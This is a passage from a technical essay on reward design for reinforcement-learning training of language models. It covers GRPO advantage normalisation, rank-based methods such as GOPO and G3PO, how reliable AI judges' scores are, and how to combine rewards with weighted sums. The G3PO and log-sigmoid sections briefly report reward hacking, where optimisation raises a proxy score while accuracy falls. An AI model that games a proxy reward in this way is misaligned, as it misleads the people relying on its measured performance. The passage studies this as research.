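| The same as the second row, without the division | 52.9% |
| No division and no prediction reward | 57.9% |

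Removing the division from the start of training prevented the collapse, though the prediction reward still brought no benefit. Agents that had already collapsed did not recover when the division was switched off. PPO and RLOO, which don't divide by a group's spread, did not collapse with the same reward. When Wang replaced the prediction reward with random noise of equal variance, GRPO's success rate fell by about half during training but not to zero. Enlarging noise slows learning, but enlarging a reward that the agent can control gives it something else to pursue.

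Most of these results come from single runs, all with one family of models, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The cancellation, however, follows from simple algebra and holds as long as the bonus accounts for most of the spread in a group. Designers usually add such bonuses to tasks that agents mostly fail, where this is often the case. Making the bonus smaller then does little to reduce its effect on training.

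### Rewards that depend on the rest of the group

Everything so far assumes that an answer's reward depends only on that answer. Some designers now also reward answers for differing from others in the group, to stop a model from repeating itself. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that subtracting the group's mean, which is normally harmless, changes the objective when rewards depend on the other answers in this way.

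When answers earn a bonus for being different, an unusual answer raises the rewards of the others in its group as well as its own. The gradient of the group's average reward gives this effect on the others a weight of 1. Subtracting the mean changes the weight to −1/(K − 1) in a group of K answers, so higher rewards for the others count against the answer, and each answer is trained to beat the others. In a group of two, both answers receive the same bonus and it cancels, so GRPO can't distinguish two different good answers from the same good answer written twice. The bonus keeps a third of the weight it has in the gradient of the average reward when there are four answers per group, and three sevenths when there are eight.

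Dividing by the standard deviation adds a further distortion. Gao and colleagues tested this with four options worth 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, plus a bonus of up to 1 for differing from the rest of the group. The average reward is highest, by their formula, when the model picks the option worth 1 about 54% of the time. The table shows how often the model picks that option after training settles.

| Answers per group | Without the division | With the division |
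|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 87.5% | 68.6% |
| 6 | 81.3% | 81.4% |
| 8 | 79.2% | 71.3% |

The division shifts the best option's share by up to 0.19, and the shift doesn't grow or shrink steadily with group size. These values are calculated, but a 9-billion-parameter model trained with the division came within 0.01 of them for groups of four and eight. Nobody chose the size of the shift, but in this example it happens to bring the model closer to the intended mix.

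Dividing by the spread did not help on a more realistic task, in which the model answered survey questions as a random adult from a given country and its answers were supposed to match the real distribution of opinion there. The untrained model had a squared error of 0.20. After GRPO training with groups of two, the model almost always gave the majority answer, and its error rose to 0.49 without the division and 0.51 with it. With groups of four, the error was 0.18 without the division and 0.21 with it. An estimator that credits each answer with its effect on the whole group's reward, which Gao and colleagues call Team-GRPO, reduced the error to 0.08 with groups of two and 0.07 with groups of four.

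## Should the optimizer see only the ranks?

With two answers per prompt, GRPO already learns only from their order. Some researchers think optimizers should learn only from order in larger groups too. Reward models for qualities like helpfulness learn from comparisons, and a comparison shows which of two answers is better but not by how much. If the order of the scores is reliable and the gaps between them are not, an optimizer that ignores the gaps might learn more from the same scores.

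### Order and spacing in AI judges' scores

*Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) compares AI judges with workers who rated AI answers to tasks from occupations they knew. The workers used a nine-point scale on which 7 means that an answer is just good enough to use without edits. The survey contained 45,796 ratings. The 33 judges, which differed in model, prompt or fine-tuning, scored the 4,501 answers in the test set. Lyu and Thompson distinguish three kinds of validity. A judge has ordinal validity if it ranks the answers to a task as workers do, cardinal validity if the level and spread of its scores match theirs, and aggregate validity if its averages for tasks and occupations match theirs.

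All the judges ordered answers better than chance, but they differed widely in how high they scored them. Workers found 61.1% of the answers acceptable, while the judges accepted between 3.0% and 97.9%. Two judges with almost identical accuracy on pairs gave average scores 4.4 points apart. The judge with the smallest average error, GPT-OSS-120B, scored answers only 0.12 points too high on average. It still accepted 78.4% of them, 17.3 percentage points more than the workers did, because its scores clustered near the cutoff of 7.

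Most of this would not affect GRPO. A judge that is too strict, even by a different amount on each task, produces the same advantages as a fair one, because GRPO subtracts each group's mean. Errors in the spacing or order of answers to the same prompt would matter, and the judges ordered answers less well than the paper's title suggests. The median judge agreed with workers on 63% of pairs and the best on 66%, counting a judge's tie as half an agreement. A simple statistical model that had learned from the workers' ratings which words they liked reached 64%. Some of the disagreement must come from the workers, since each answer had only one rating.

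*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) provides better evidence on spacing. Nine language models answered ten questions about each of 5,990 social media comments, ranging from whether the comment was disrespectful to whether it called for genocide. A Rasch model, which separates the hatefulness of a comment from the difficulty of a question and the strictness of a rater, then put the comments on a scale. The comments fell in much the same order as on a scale based on human ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.916, but the questions about dehumanization, violence and genocide were much further apart on the language models' scale.

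On those three questions, the steps of the five-point rating scale were also out of order. It should take a more hateful comment to move a rater from "agree" to "strongly agree" than to move the rater up to "agree". If those thresholds are reversed, "agree" is never the most likely rating, however hateful the comment. The models still agreed with one another fairly well on the violence question, so agreement between judges doesn't show that the steps of a scale are equal, or even in the right order.

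Another problem is that scores can bunch at a few values, which distorts the gaps between them and creates ties that ranking can't break. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) asked language models to rate political texts from 1 to 9. Llama-3.3-70B gave most campaign advertisements either a 1 or an 8 for negativity. Asking the models to compare texts in pairs, then fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the results, gave better measurements. Averaging the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each, did better still. A text for which the model puts 60% on 8 and 40% on 7 then scores 7.6, which distinguishes it from one the model confidently rates 8. Larger models tend to put more of the probability on a single rating, so averaging smooths their scores less.

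Taken together, the studies support distrust of the gaps more than trust in the order.

### The spacing hidden in best-of-n

Best-of-n sampling returns the highest-scoring of n answers, so strictly increasing transformations, such as squaring positive scores or passing them through a sigmoid, don't change its result. A cap can change the result by creating ties for the highest score.

Best-of-n still implies a spacing. Let q be the share of the starting model's answers that score lower than a given answer. If ties are rare, the method returns this answer when it is among the n samples and the other n − 1 all score lower, so its probability changes by a factor of

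n × q^(n−1)

Best-of-n sampling multiplies the probability of an answer by about nq^(n−1), where q is the answer's percentile written as a fraction. With n = 8, this factor is about 0.06 for a median answer and 7.5 for one at the 99th percentile. Training with a KL penalty gives the same result if the reward r is log q and the penalty strength β is 1/(n − 1), because e^(r/β) is then q^(n−1).

### Evenly spaced advantages

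Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, bring ranks into training. Their method, Group Ordinal Policy Optimization, is GRPO with a different advantage. The best of G answers gets 2, the worst gets −2, and the rest are evenly spaced between them:

advantage = 2 − (rank − 1) × 4/(G − 1)

The table compares the two methods on a group with one very high score.

| Reward | GRPO advantage | GOPO advantage |
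|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | −0.58 | −2 |
| 0.91 | −0.58 | −0.67 |
| 0.92 | −0.57 | 0.67 |
| 5.0 | 1.73 | 2 |

GRPO treats the first three answers as equally bad, while GOPO reinforces the one that scored 0.92. If the reward model gave the 5.0 by mistake, GRPO reinforces only that answer. GOPO reinforces it slightly more strongly, but the model also learns from the differences among the other three.

The formula equals four times the share of the group's other answers that this answer beats, minus 2. On average, then, an answer's advantage depends only on how likely it is to beat another answer from the current model. Vojnovic and Yun found the same for GRPO with groups of two, and GOPO extends this result to groups of any size.

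Choi and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GOPO and GRPO, using groups of eight answers, on summarizing Reddit posts (TL;DR) and on open-ended chat (UltraChat). GPT-5 then compared the two methods' answers after equal numbers of training steps. The table shows how often GPT-5 preferred the GOPO answers at the middle of three sampling temperatures.

| Model | TL;DR, average over training | TL;DR, end | UltraChat, average over training | UltraChat, end |
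|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 55% | 58% | 51% | 50% |
| Qwen3-4B | 53% | 54% | 53% | 52% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57% | 54% | 53% | 56% |

GOPO's lead over GRPO is real but small, and close to zero for the smallest model on chat. The stronger result is that GOPO reached GRPO's best score on held-out prompts in roughly half as many steps.

GOPO's larger advantages may explain part of this. With groups of eight and no ties, its average squared advantage is 1.71, compared with 1 for GRPO. When the loss includes a KL penalty, larger advantages make the penalty relatively weaker, and Adam doesn't correct for this. Choi and colleagues report that GOPO's models moved away from the starting model faster. A fairer test would have compared models that had moved equally far, as Wang, Nagpal and colleagues did when they tested the log-sigmoid.

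### What ranks throw away

In the group with the outlier, a reward model with typical errors of 0.05 could easily have put the three low scores in any order, yet GOPO sets the advantages of neighbouring answers 1.33 apart. GRPO can also magnify noise. Evenly spaced rewards of 0.90, 0.91, 0.92 and 0.93 give advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, which is GOPO's pattern at two thirds of the size. The two methods produce different patterns only when the gaps between rewards are uneven. Choi and colleagues consider it a strength that ranks amplify small but reliable differences. But when judges get a third of pairs wrong, I expect many of the small differences to be unreliable.

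Ranking also discards how much worse a bad answer is. Suppose three sound answers to a medical question score 9.0, 8.9 and 8.8, and a dangerous one scores 0. GRPO gives the sound answers advantages between 0.55 and 0.60 and the dangerous one −1.73. GOPO gives the four answers 2, 0.67, −0.67 and −2, so it discourages the third sound answer for scoring slightly below the other two.

A more basic difficulty is that the chance of winning a comparison may not rank policies at all. Take three models that write answers with the following scores, each a third of the time:

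| Model | Scores | Beats |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4, 9 | B, in 5 of 9 pairings |
| B | 1, 6, 8 | C, in 5 of 9 pairings |
| C | 3, 5, 7 | A, in 5 of 9 pairings |

All three average 5, and each beats one of the others and loses to the third. If a model can learn to write the best answer every time, the cycle does no harm, because that answer never loses. If it can only reach a compromise, the order of the scores alone may not determine which compromise is best.

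Ranking also needs a rule for ties. GOPO's formula gives every answer its own rank, so software that breaks ties arbitrarily would encourage one of two equally scored answers and discourage the other. This would happen often with judges that tend to give the same few scores.

### Rewards for the least bad failure

An answer's rank also depends on which other answers the model sampled with it. The answer that scored 0.92 would get −2 in a group where the others scored 0.93 or more. GRPO has a milder form of this problem, because it compares every answer with the group's mean. *CoRPO* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that with graded rewards, a failing answer can get a positive advantage just because the others scored even lower.

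In one experiment, Qwen3-8B was trained to judge which of two solutions to a problem was correct. The reward was 1 or 0.5 for a right verdict, depending on how clearly the model preferred the correct solution, and −1 or −2 for a wrong one. In one group, the mean reward was −1.125, so a wrong verdict that earned −1 had an advantage of 0.125 before any division by the spread. In a batch from early in training, 18% of answers were failures with positive advantages.

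Their remedy is to subtract the group's mean only if it is above a threshold for correctness, and otherwise to subtract the threshold:

advantage = reward − max(threshold, group mean)

With a threshold of 0, the wrong verdict gets −1. The table shows average accuracy over 16 attempts per problem.

| Trained on | Tested on | GRPO | CoRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Coding | 67.1% | 65.5% |
| Coding | Maths | 60.2% | 61.7% |
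| Maths | Maths | 63.0% | 61.5% |
| Maths | Coding | 47.0% | 47.2% |

Garg and colleagues conclude that CoRPO generalizes better, but the table supports this modestly at best. CoRPO's scores rise by 1.5 points in one case and 0.2 in another on the unfamiliar subject, and fall by about 1.5 points on the familiar one.

The argument against rewarding failures is also weaker than it sounds, because subtracting a fixed number from every reward doesn't change the average direction of the updates. Over many samples, CoRPO still favours an answer worth −1 over one worth −2. It does change individual updates. When every sampled answer gets a negative advantage, the update moves probability to answers the model didn't sample, which may keep its behaviour more varied. Ranks don't have this effect, because GOPO gives the best answer in a group the full advantage of 2 even when every answer failed.

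### Correctness first, then preference

*G3PO* (Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues, 2026) ranks all correct answers above all incorrect ones, then orders each set by the score of a process reward model, which judges the steps of the reasoning. Answers that tie on both correctness and process score share their average rank, and the ranks become advantages from 2 to −2, as in GOPO. In a group of six with three correct answers, an incorrect answer with the highest process score in the group gets −0.4, whereas GOPO would give it 2.

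On seven sets of maths problems, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 42.1% when trained with G3PO, compared with 37.4% with GRPO on correctness and 37.1% with GOPO on the process score. Training with GRPO on a weighted sum of the two signals reached 39.5% with the best of three weightings, so the ordering seems to help beyond the information gained by using both signals. These figures come from single runs.

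Training for three times as long raised the process score without raising accuracy, a sign of reward hacking. With an equally weighted sum, the process score rose from 0.65 to 0.91 while accuracy fell by 1.6 points. With G3PO, the process score rose from 0.64 to 0.77 and accuracy fell by 0.5 points. G3PO limits the damage because it doesn't let the process score lift an incorrect answer above a correct one.

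G3PO ranks correct answers above incorrect ones but doesn't preserve the distance between them. If one answer in eight is correct, its advantage is 2 and the best incorrect answer's is 1.43. Three of the seven incorrect answers have positive advantages, whereas GRPO with a pass/fail reward would give all seven −0.38. If all eight are incorrect, the process score alone determines the update. Pronesti and colleagues add that the method relies entirely on the checker, so a correct answer that the checker rejects ranks below every answer it accepts.

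### Comparing ranges of scores

Lee, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *Range-GRPO*, deal with unreliable gaps without giving them up. They replace each score with a range, which a calibration method makes wide enough to contain the true reward about 90% of the time. The optimizer compares the midpoints c of every pair of ranges and gives less weight to pairs with large half-widths h:

advantage of answer i = (1/G) × sum over j of (cᵢ − cⱼ) × λ/(hᵢ + hⱼ + λ)

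If every range shrinks to a point, this is the reward minus the group's mean, as in Dr. GRPO. Near-ties stay near-ties because their midpoints hardly differ.

In the paper's example, three answers have these ranges and true rewards, with λ = 1.

| Range | Midpoint | True reward | Advantage from midpoints alone | Range-GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 to 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.113 | 0.082 |
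| 0.50 to 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.56 | −0.007 | 0.002 |
| 0.40 to 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.40 | −0.107 | −0.085 |

The second answer is the best, but its midpoint is just below the average, so the midpoints alone would give it a negative advantage. Range-GRPO gives less weight to its loss to the first answer, whose score is very uncertain, and nearly full weight to its win over the third. This makes the second answer's advantage positive, though the first answer's is still much larger.

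Lee and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,024 maths problems with known answers and 1,024 general questions without them. The model averaged 42.7% on maths tests and 56.6% on other subjects, while the best competing method averaged 40.6% and 52.9%. A model trained with the answers to all the questions scored 41.9% and 57.8%. In a smaller synthetic test, the method led by 7.6 points, but results varied by about as much between runs.

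Range-GRPO relies on more than the order of its scores, and on more than GRPO does, because its constant λ is in the same units as the rewards. Multiplying all rewards by 100 while leaving λ at 1 would reduce the weight on the first comparison from 0.72 to 0.03, but the weight on a pair of exact scores would stay at 1.

### Ordinal rewards outside language models

In games and robotics, a policy receives many rewards over time, and ranks can't be added up. Instead of adding rewards, the agent in *Deep Ordinal Reinforcement Learning* (Zap, Joppen and Fürnkranz, 2019) replaces them with tiers, from worst to best, and estimates how often each tier will follow each action, with later rewards discounted. It turns these counts into proportions and picks the action most likely to produce a better tier than a randomly chosen alternative, with ties counting half.

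They tested the method on two standard control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a two-part arm. With the original rewards, the method did about as well as an ordinary deep Q-network after 1,000 episodes. They then subtracted the lowest reward from every reward and divided by 100. With these rewards, the ordinary network's success rate on the arm task was about 60%, compared with nearly 100% for the ordinal one. The comparison favours the ordinal agent by design, since the change doesn't alter the tiers. But it shrinks the ordinary agent's rewards and moves their zero point, which can matter when episodes vary in length.

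The method's rule permits worse trades than the ones it is partly meant to prevent, in which numerical rewards let several cured patients make up for one death. Suppose one treatment cures 60% of patients and kills the rest, while another leaves everyone alive but ill. The agent chooses the first because it produces the better tier 60% of the time. With numerical rewards, a large enough penalty for death could prevent this choice. The method also discards the number of rewards when it turns counts into proportions, so it can treat a single good outcome the same as a long series of them.

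*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) uses ordinal information only to learn the reward. People watch a simulated robot and rate each run, for example as bad, neutral or good. At each training step, the method takes one run from each rating class, adds up the reward model's predicted rewards for each run, and ranks the totals. It then adjusts the reward model to bring these ranks closer to the ratings. Ordinary ranks jump when two totals swap places, so the method uses a smooth approximation that works with gradient-based training.

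An earlier method pushed the predicted totals in each class towards the middle of a preset interval, which assumed a spacing between the classes. Kharyal and colleagues prove that their method assumes no such spacing. If the ratings contain no errors and the ranking is exact, the rewards that minimise its loss are exactly those that put every run in a higher class above every run in a lower one. In tests on simulated robots, the method matched or outperformed existing methods that learn from ratings or preferences.

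The robot then trains to maximise the expected return under the learned reward, so the gaps between scores matter again. The ratings place a neutral run between a good one and a bad one, but they don't determine how close it scores to either. They therefore don't determine whether the robot prefers a neutral run to an even chance of a good or a bad one.

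## What does adding scores of different kinds assume?

Designers usually want several things from a model at once, and neither scores nor ranks on one quality show how much of it is worth giving up for another. The usual solution is to multiply each score by a weight and add the results. Suppose a model's answers earn

score = correct − 0.1 × length

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the optimizer maximises the average score. With length in thousands of tokens (the pieces of words that language models write), a correct answer of length 3 scores 0.7 and a wrong answer of length 1 scores −0.1. If a colleague changes the code to count single tokens and leaves the weight alone, the same two answers score −299 and −100. The wrong answer now wins, and the optimizer will teach the model to write as little as possible.

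The weight on a length penalty sets an exchange rate between correct answers and tokens. If a correct answer scores 1, it is worth 10,000 tokens when the penalty is 0.1 per thousand tokens, but only 10 tokens when the penalty is 0.1 per token. The same rate applies to averages. At 0.1 per thousand tokens, a model that becomes one percentage point more accurate by writing 100 more tokens per answer has the same average score as before. Multiplying the whole score by a positive constant keeps the exchange rate, but multiplying only one term changes it.

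Munda and Nardo (2005), in *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators*, describe a common mistake about such weights. Designers of indices that rank countries tend to give larger weights to the variables they consider more important. But a weight in a sum has a unit, so it must change when the variable's unit changes, even if the variable's importance stays the same. In the example above, the weight on length should have fallen from 0.1 to 0.0001 when the unit changed, although brevity was still just as important.

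Putting all variables on a scale from 0 to 1 doesn't solve this. In one of their examples, losing a percentage point of protected species is worth 100 million euros of GDP. If the designer divides every GDP by the largest one in the table, 100 billion euros, then 100 million becomes 0.001. If the designer then adds an economy twice that size, 100 million becomes 0.0005, and the weight on GDP has to double to preserve the trade-off.

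Scientific evidence sometimes determines how to weight different quantities in a sum. In *Constructing Meaningful Sustainability Indices*, Welsch gives the example of phosphorus and nitrogen, which both over-fertilise water and soil. A tonne of phosphorus does about as much damage as ten tonnes of nitrogen, so an index can add the two in any units as long as the weights reflect that ratio. There is no similar ratio for weighting correctness against length.

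### What each scale allows

If two scores only express an order, the ranking by their sum can depend on which numbers stand for the grades. Suppose a grader rates accuracy and politeness from 1 to 3. Answer P gets 3 for accuracy and 1 for politeness, and answer Q gets 2 for both, so they tie at 4. Relabelling the top accuracy grade as 5 keeps the grades in the same order but puts P ahead by 6 to 4. Relabelling the middle accuracy grade as 2.9 instead also keeps the order but puts Q ahead by 4.9 to 4.

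Ebert and Welsch (2004), in *Meaningful environmental indices*, worked out which combinations keep their order on stronger scales. They assumed that the index varies continuously with the scores and rises when all the scores rise. The table gives Welsch's summary of their results.

| Scales of the scores | Combinations with a stable order |
|---|---|
| Interval, each with its own zero and unit | One score alone, ignoring the others |
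| Interval, separate zeros but linked units | Weighted sum |
| Positive ratio, unrelated units | Weighted product or geometric mean |
| Positive ratio, linked units | Many, including sums and geometric means |
| One interval and one ratio, unrelated units | One score alone |

"Linked" means that rescaling one score requires rescaling the others by the same factor. In practice, this happens when the weights convert between the units and change whenever the units do.

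Welsch illustrates the third row with Dutch pollution figures. Between 1980 and 1985, sulphur dioxide fell from 210 to 200 kilograms per hectare, while phosphorus rose from 306,000 to 310,000 tonnes.

| Unit for phosphorus | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands of tonnes | 258 → 255 | 253.5 → 249.0 |
| Hundreds of tonnes | 1,635 → 1,650 | 801.6 → 787.4 |

Changing the unit of one score can turn an improvement in the arithmetic mean into a decline. The geometric mean, which is the square root of the product of the two scores, ranks results the same way in either unit. Making one unit ten times smaller multiplies every product by ten, so their order stays the same.

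Multiplying scores works only for ratio scales. The score pairs (1, 10) and (4, 4) have products of 10 and 16. If the first score has an arbitrary zero and someone adds 10 to it, the products become 110 and 56, which reverses the order. Raw Bradley-Terry scores have an arbitrary zero, so they are unsuitable for multiplying. A zero in any one score also makes the whole product zero. If a designer multiplies correctness by a measure of brevity, every wrong answer scores 0, so the optimizer gets no extra reward for a short wrong answer over a long one.

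A geometric mean has an exchange rate too, but between proportional changes. With equal weights, doubling one score makes up for halving the other. Whether that trade is sensible is a separate question. Roberts, Roberts and Tsoukiàs (2025), in *Meaningful, useful and legitimate information in the use of index numbers*, distinguish conclusions that don't depend on arbitrary choices of scale from those that are useful for the decision at hand.

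The geometric mean of two scores is the square root of their product. The two formulas therefore rank single answers identically, but they can rank gambles over answers differently, as can any reward and its square root.

Adding ranks avoids the need for common units but can produce cycles, as pairwise comparisons between models can. In another of Welsch's examples, three pollutants have levels of 2, 6 and 3 in the first year, 4, 4 and 4 in the second, and 1, 5 and 5 in the third. The second year is worse than the first, the third is worse than the second, and the first is worse than the third, each time on two of the three pollutants.

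### Why a single reward has to be a weighted sum

Suppose each person in a group, and the group as a whole, has a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function over the same finite set of outcomes. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if the group is indifferent between any two gambles that everyone in it is indifferent between, the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the individual utilities, plus a constant. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, because each person's utility has an arbitrary unit.

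Skalse and Abate prove a counterpart for rewards, in which the individual rewards take the place of the people and trajectories take the place of the outcomes. Suppose a goal ranks policies by their expected returns under several rewards. If a single Markovian reward, which depends only on the current step, produces the same ranking, then some weighted sum of the original rewards does too.

The proof relies on the fact that a policy's expected return is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward for each action times the discounted number of times the policy is expected to take it. Every expected return is therefore a linear function of the same list of counts. Two policies that tie on all the original rewards must also tie on the combined one, and a linear function with this property must be a weighted sum of the original ones. Harsanyi's own proof doesn't cover this case because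 it assumes finitely many outcomes and all possible gambles over them, whereas a program can have infinitely many trajectories and can choose only among the gambles its policies produce.

Skalse and Abate give four reasonable goals that the theorem excludes.

A weighted sum can't enforce a strict priority order among policies, in which accuracy always comes first and style only breaks ties. If accuracy has a weight of 100 and style scores range from 0 to 1, no style score can make up for a single wrong answer. But a policy can still raise its average score by giving up a little accuracy for better style. A model that is right 90% of the time with a style score of 0 averages 90, while one that is right 89.9% of the time with a style score of 1 averages 90.9. A larger weight reduces the accuracy that can be lost this way but doesn't eliminate the loss.

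A weighted sum cannot represent the goal of making the lower of two expected returns as high as possible. Suppose one policy earns 10 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, and another earns 0 and 10. Choosing between them with equal probability gives an expected return of 5 on each, which is better than either policy by this standard. A weighted sum gives the mixture the average of the two policies' totals, so it can never rank the mixture above both.

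Suppose a policy passes if its safety return is at least 0.9, and nothing else matters. Returns of 0.5 and 0.8 then count equally, because both fail. A weighted sum treats them equally only if safety has zero weight, but then it also treats them the same as 0.95, which passes.

**Constraints.** Suppose a policy should be as safe as possible while its safety return is below a threshold, and as fast as possible once it reaches the threshold. Below the threshold, no gain in speed justifies any loss of safety, but above it, any gain in speed justifies some loss. A weighted sum can't represent this goal because it trades speed against safety at the same rate on both sides of the threshold. The taxi with a minimum safety margin, which violated the independence axiom, had a goal of this kind.

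The exceptions are cases where the extra goal has no effect. A single reward can express a worst-case goal if the same component is the lowest for every policy, and it can express a constraint if every policy meets it or none can exceed its threshold. If one reward takes priority over the others, only that reward matters when each of the others ranks policies the same way it does, the opposite way or not at all.

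The theorem is about the whole ordering of policies. Skalse and Abate also show that for any fixed rule for choosing actions, some ordinary reward makes that rule optimal. This is little help in practice, because a designer who already knew the best rule wouldn't need the optimizer.

### Optimizing goals that a sum can't express

Researchers have built algorithms for several of these goals, including priority orders and constraints. A common way to handle a constraint is to keep the weighted sum but adjust the weight on safety, raising it while the policy breaks the limit and lowering it when the policy is well within the limit.

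Skalse and Abate suggest a more general method for any goal that is a smooth function U of the expected returns J₁ to J_k. The optimizer follows the gradient

∇U = (∂U/∂J₁) × ∇J₁ + … + (∂U/∂J_k) × ∇J_k

At any moment this is the gradient of a weighted sum, but the weights depend on the policy's current returns. If U is log J₁ + log J₂, which ranks policies by the geometric mean of their returns, the weights are 1/J₁ and 1/J₂. A policy that averages 2 for helpfulness and 8 for safety then gets four times as much credit for an extra point of helpfulness as for an extra point of safety. The worst-case goal isn't smooth, but a smooth approximation of the minimum can replace it.

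A designer also has to choose whether to combine the average scores or the scores of each answer. Suppose half of a model's answers score 10 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, and the other half score 0 and 10. The lower of the two averages is 5, but the average of each answer's lower score is 0. Someone who wants every answer to be both helpful and safe should use each answer's lower score. For a language model that gets one reward per answer, that score is an ordinary reward. The theorem doesn't rule it out, because the resulting ranking depends on more than the two averages.

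Subramani and colleagues compared 17 ways of specifying goals. None could both express most of the goals that the others could and be easily optimized with current methods, so designers have to pick one that suits the task.

### Log-sigmoid sums as a logical "and"

Wang and colleagues combine scores answer by answer. Their log-sigmoid turns a Bradley-Terry score into the logarithm of the probability that people prefer the answer to a reference, and adding logarithms multiplies the probabilities:

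log σ(r₁ − reference₁) + log σ(r₂ − reference₂) = log(p₁ × p₂)

If the two judgments are independent, p₁ × p₂ is the probability that the answer is good in both respects.

In the paper's example, one answer beats the reference with a probability of 0.9 on each of two qualities, and a second answer does so with probabilities of 0.45 and 0.99. The two answers tie when their raw scores are added, because Bradley-Terry scores are log odds, so adding them multiplies the odds, and both products are 81 (9 × 9 for the first answer and 9/11 × 99 for the second). Adding the log-sigmoids of the scores instead multiplies the probabilities, which gives 0.81 for the first answer and 0.45 for the second. With a KL penalty of strength β = 1, training on the raw sum therefore leaves the odds between the two answers unchanged, while training on the sum of log-sigmoids multiplies the odds of the first answer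 over the second by 1.8.

The log-sigmoid does this by changing how much a raw point of each quality counts as an answer improves. Its slope is 1 − p, so for the answer with p at 0.45 on one quality and 0.99 on the other, a raw point of the weaker quality counts as much as 0.55/0.01 = 55 raw points of the stronger one. When raw scores are added, a point of either quality always counts the same. Choosing references takes the place of choosing weights, because a lower reference makes a quality's transformed score level off sooner and so shifts training toward the other quality.

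Independence here means that, for a given prompt and answer, the verdict on one quality doesn't depend on the verdict on the other. Helpfulness and harmlessness can still be related across different answers. The assumption can fail if, for example, some raters are strict about everything. That wouldn't change the ranking in the paper's example, because however the verdicts are related, the chance of being good on both counts is between 0.8 and 0.9 for the balanced answer and between 0.44 and 0.45 for the lopsided one. It could change the ranking of an answer with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.6. Assuming independence, that answer's chance of being good on both counts is 0.36, which puts it below the lopsided answer, but if the same raters approve of both qualities, the true figure is 0.6.

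Wang and colleagues tested the log-sigmoid sum on helpfulness and harmlessness, using the same small version of PaLM 2 as in their single-reward experiments. They compared it with a weighted sum of raw scores, using the best of nine weightings for the latter. An answer counted as a win if the larger reward model from the single-reward experiments scored it above the starting model's median answer on both qualities. The log-sigmoid sum won more often at every distance from the starting model, both in PPO training and when it was used to pick the best of up to 191 sampled answers.

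Some of this gain comes from combining the scores as an "and", and some from the ceiling on each score. Close to the starting model there was little reward hacking to prevent, so the advantage there probably comes from the "and". Farther from the starting model, the models trained on raw sums got worse and the gap widened. Raw sums also produced more answers that did very well on one quality and badly on the other. The test favours the log-sigmoid by design, since an answer had to do well on both qualities to win. A designer who would accept an occasional unhelpful answer in return for very helpful ones would want a different test, and perhaps a different way of adding the scores.

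### Checking weights against cases

Driving is a good test of weighted sums because it involves many goals, such as progress, collisions, traffic law, fuel, comfort and effects on other people. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviews the rewards in 19 publications and proposes eight checks for such rewards. One is to find pairs of trips where nearly everyone agrees which is better, and see whether the reward scores that trip higher. Another is to work out how much risk the weights make worth taking. Most of the rewards tested failed, and in some tests all of them did.

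Suppose a reward gives 0.1 points per kilometre and subtracts 10 points for a crash. A car that drives 200 kilometres and then crashes earns 10 points, while a car that stays parked earns 0. This problem only shows when someone compares whole trips, because each term has the right sign and a penalty 100 times the reward for a kilometre looks severe.

Thirteen of the 19 publications rewarded ways of driving as well as results, for example by rewarding the car for staying near the centre of its lane or penalising lane changes. Each such term adds another exchange rate. A car that loses points for changing lanes may stay too close to a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Knox and colleagues also warn against including two terms that measure the same outcome, because this in effect gives that outcome extra weight. One of their proposals is to express the whole reward in money. Every weight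 would then be a price that people outside the project could question, though this wouldn't settle what a crash should cost.

OpenAI's Rule Based Rewards (Mu et al., 2024) include a check of this kind in the choice of weights. A language model judges whether short statements are true of an answer, for example that it refuses the request or lectures the user. The reward adds a weighted term for each statement to the score from an ordinary reward model for helpfulness. Developers fit the weights to sets of answers whose intended order they already know, so that the total ranks better answers above worse ones. Fitting also accounts for the difference in units by adjusting the weights to the reward model's scale, so a new reward model would need new weights.

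The weights must put known cases in the right order, but a wide range of weights can do that. In the example with correctness and length, any penalty below 0.5 per thousand tokens ranks the correct 3,000-token answer above the wrong 1,000-token answer. At a penalty of 0.49, one percentage point of accuracy is worth about 20 extra tokens per answer. At 0.01, it is worth 1,000. Both penalties rank the two answers correctly, but they would train very different models.

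Munda and Nardo recommend asking the designer directly for the exchange rate. The designer compares two options that differ in only two respects and adjusts one until they are equally good, for instance by deciding how many extra tokens one more percentage point of accuracy would justify. With N goals, N − 1 such judgments determine all the weights up to a common factor. Munda and Nardo admit that this is much harder than rating importance, and it works only if the rate is roughly constant over the range that matters. I think it is still worth doing for most rewards, because the optimizer will apply some exchange rate whether or not anyone has thought about it.

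### The case for equal variances

Sometimes nobody can name an exchange rate between the scores. Philosophers face this problem when they ask how someone should choose while unsure which moral theory is right. One proposal is to rate each option's "choice-worthiness" under each theory, meaning the strength of the reasons for it according to that theory, then weight each rating by the probability that the theory is true and choose the option with the highest total. But each theory's ratings have an arbitrary unit, as the utilities in Harsanyi's theorem do.

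*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, 2020) argues for rescaling every theory so that its values have the same variance across the options. More speculatively, it suggests that this might also help a government weigh economic development against the environment, a problem similar to combining rewards.

Their starting point is that theories with equal probability should have an equal say. A theory that values all options equally has no influence on the choice, so they measure a theory's say by its distance from the nearest theory of that kind. For values p₁ to p_n, the nearest uniform theory gives every option the mean value m, and the distance is

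√((p₁ − m)² + … + (p_n − m)²)

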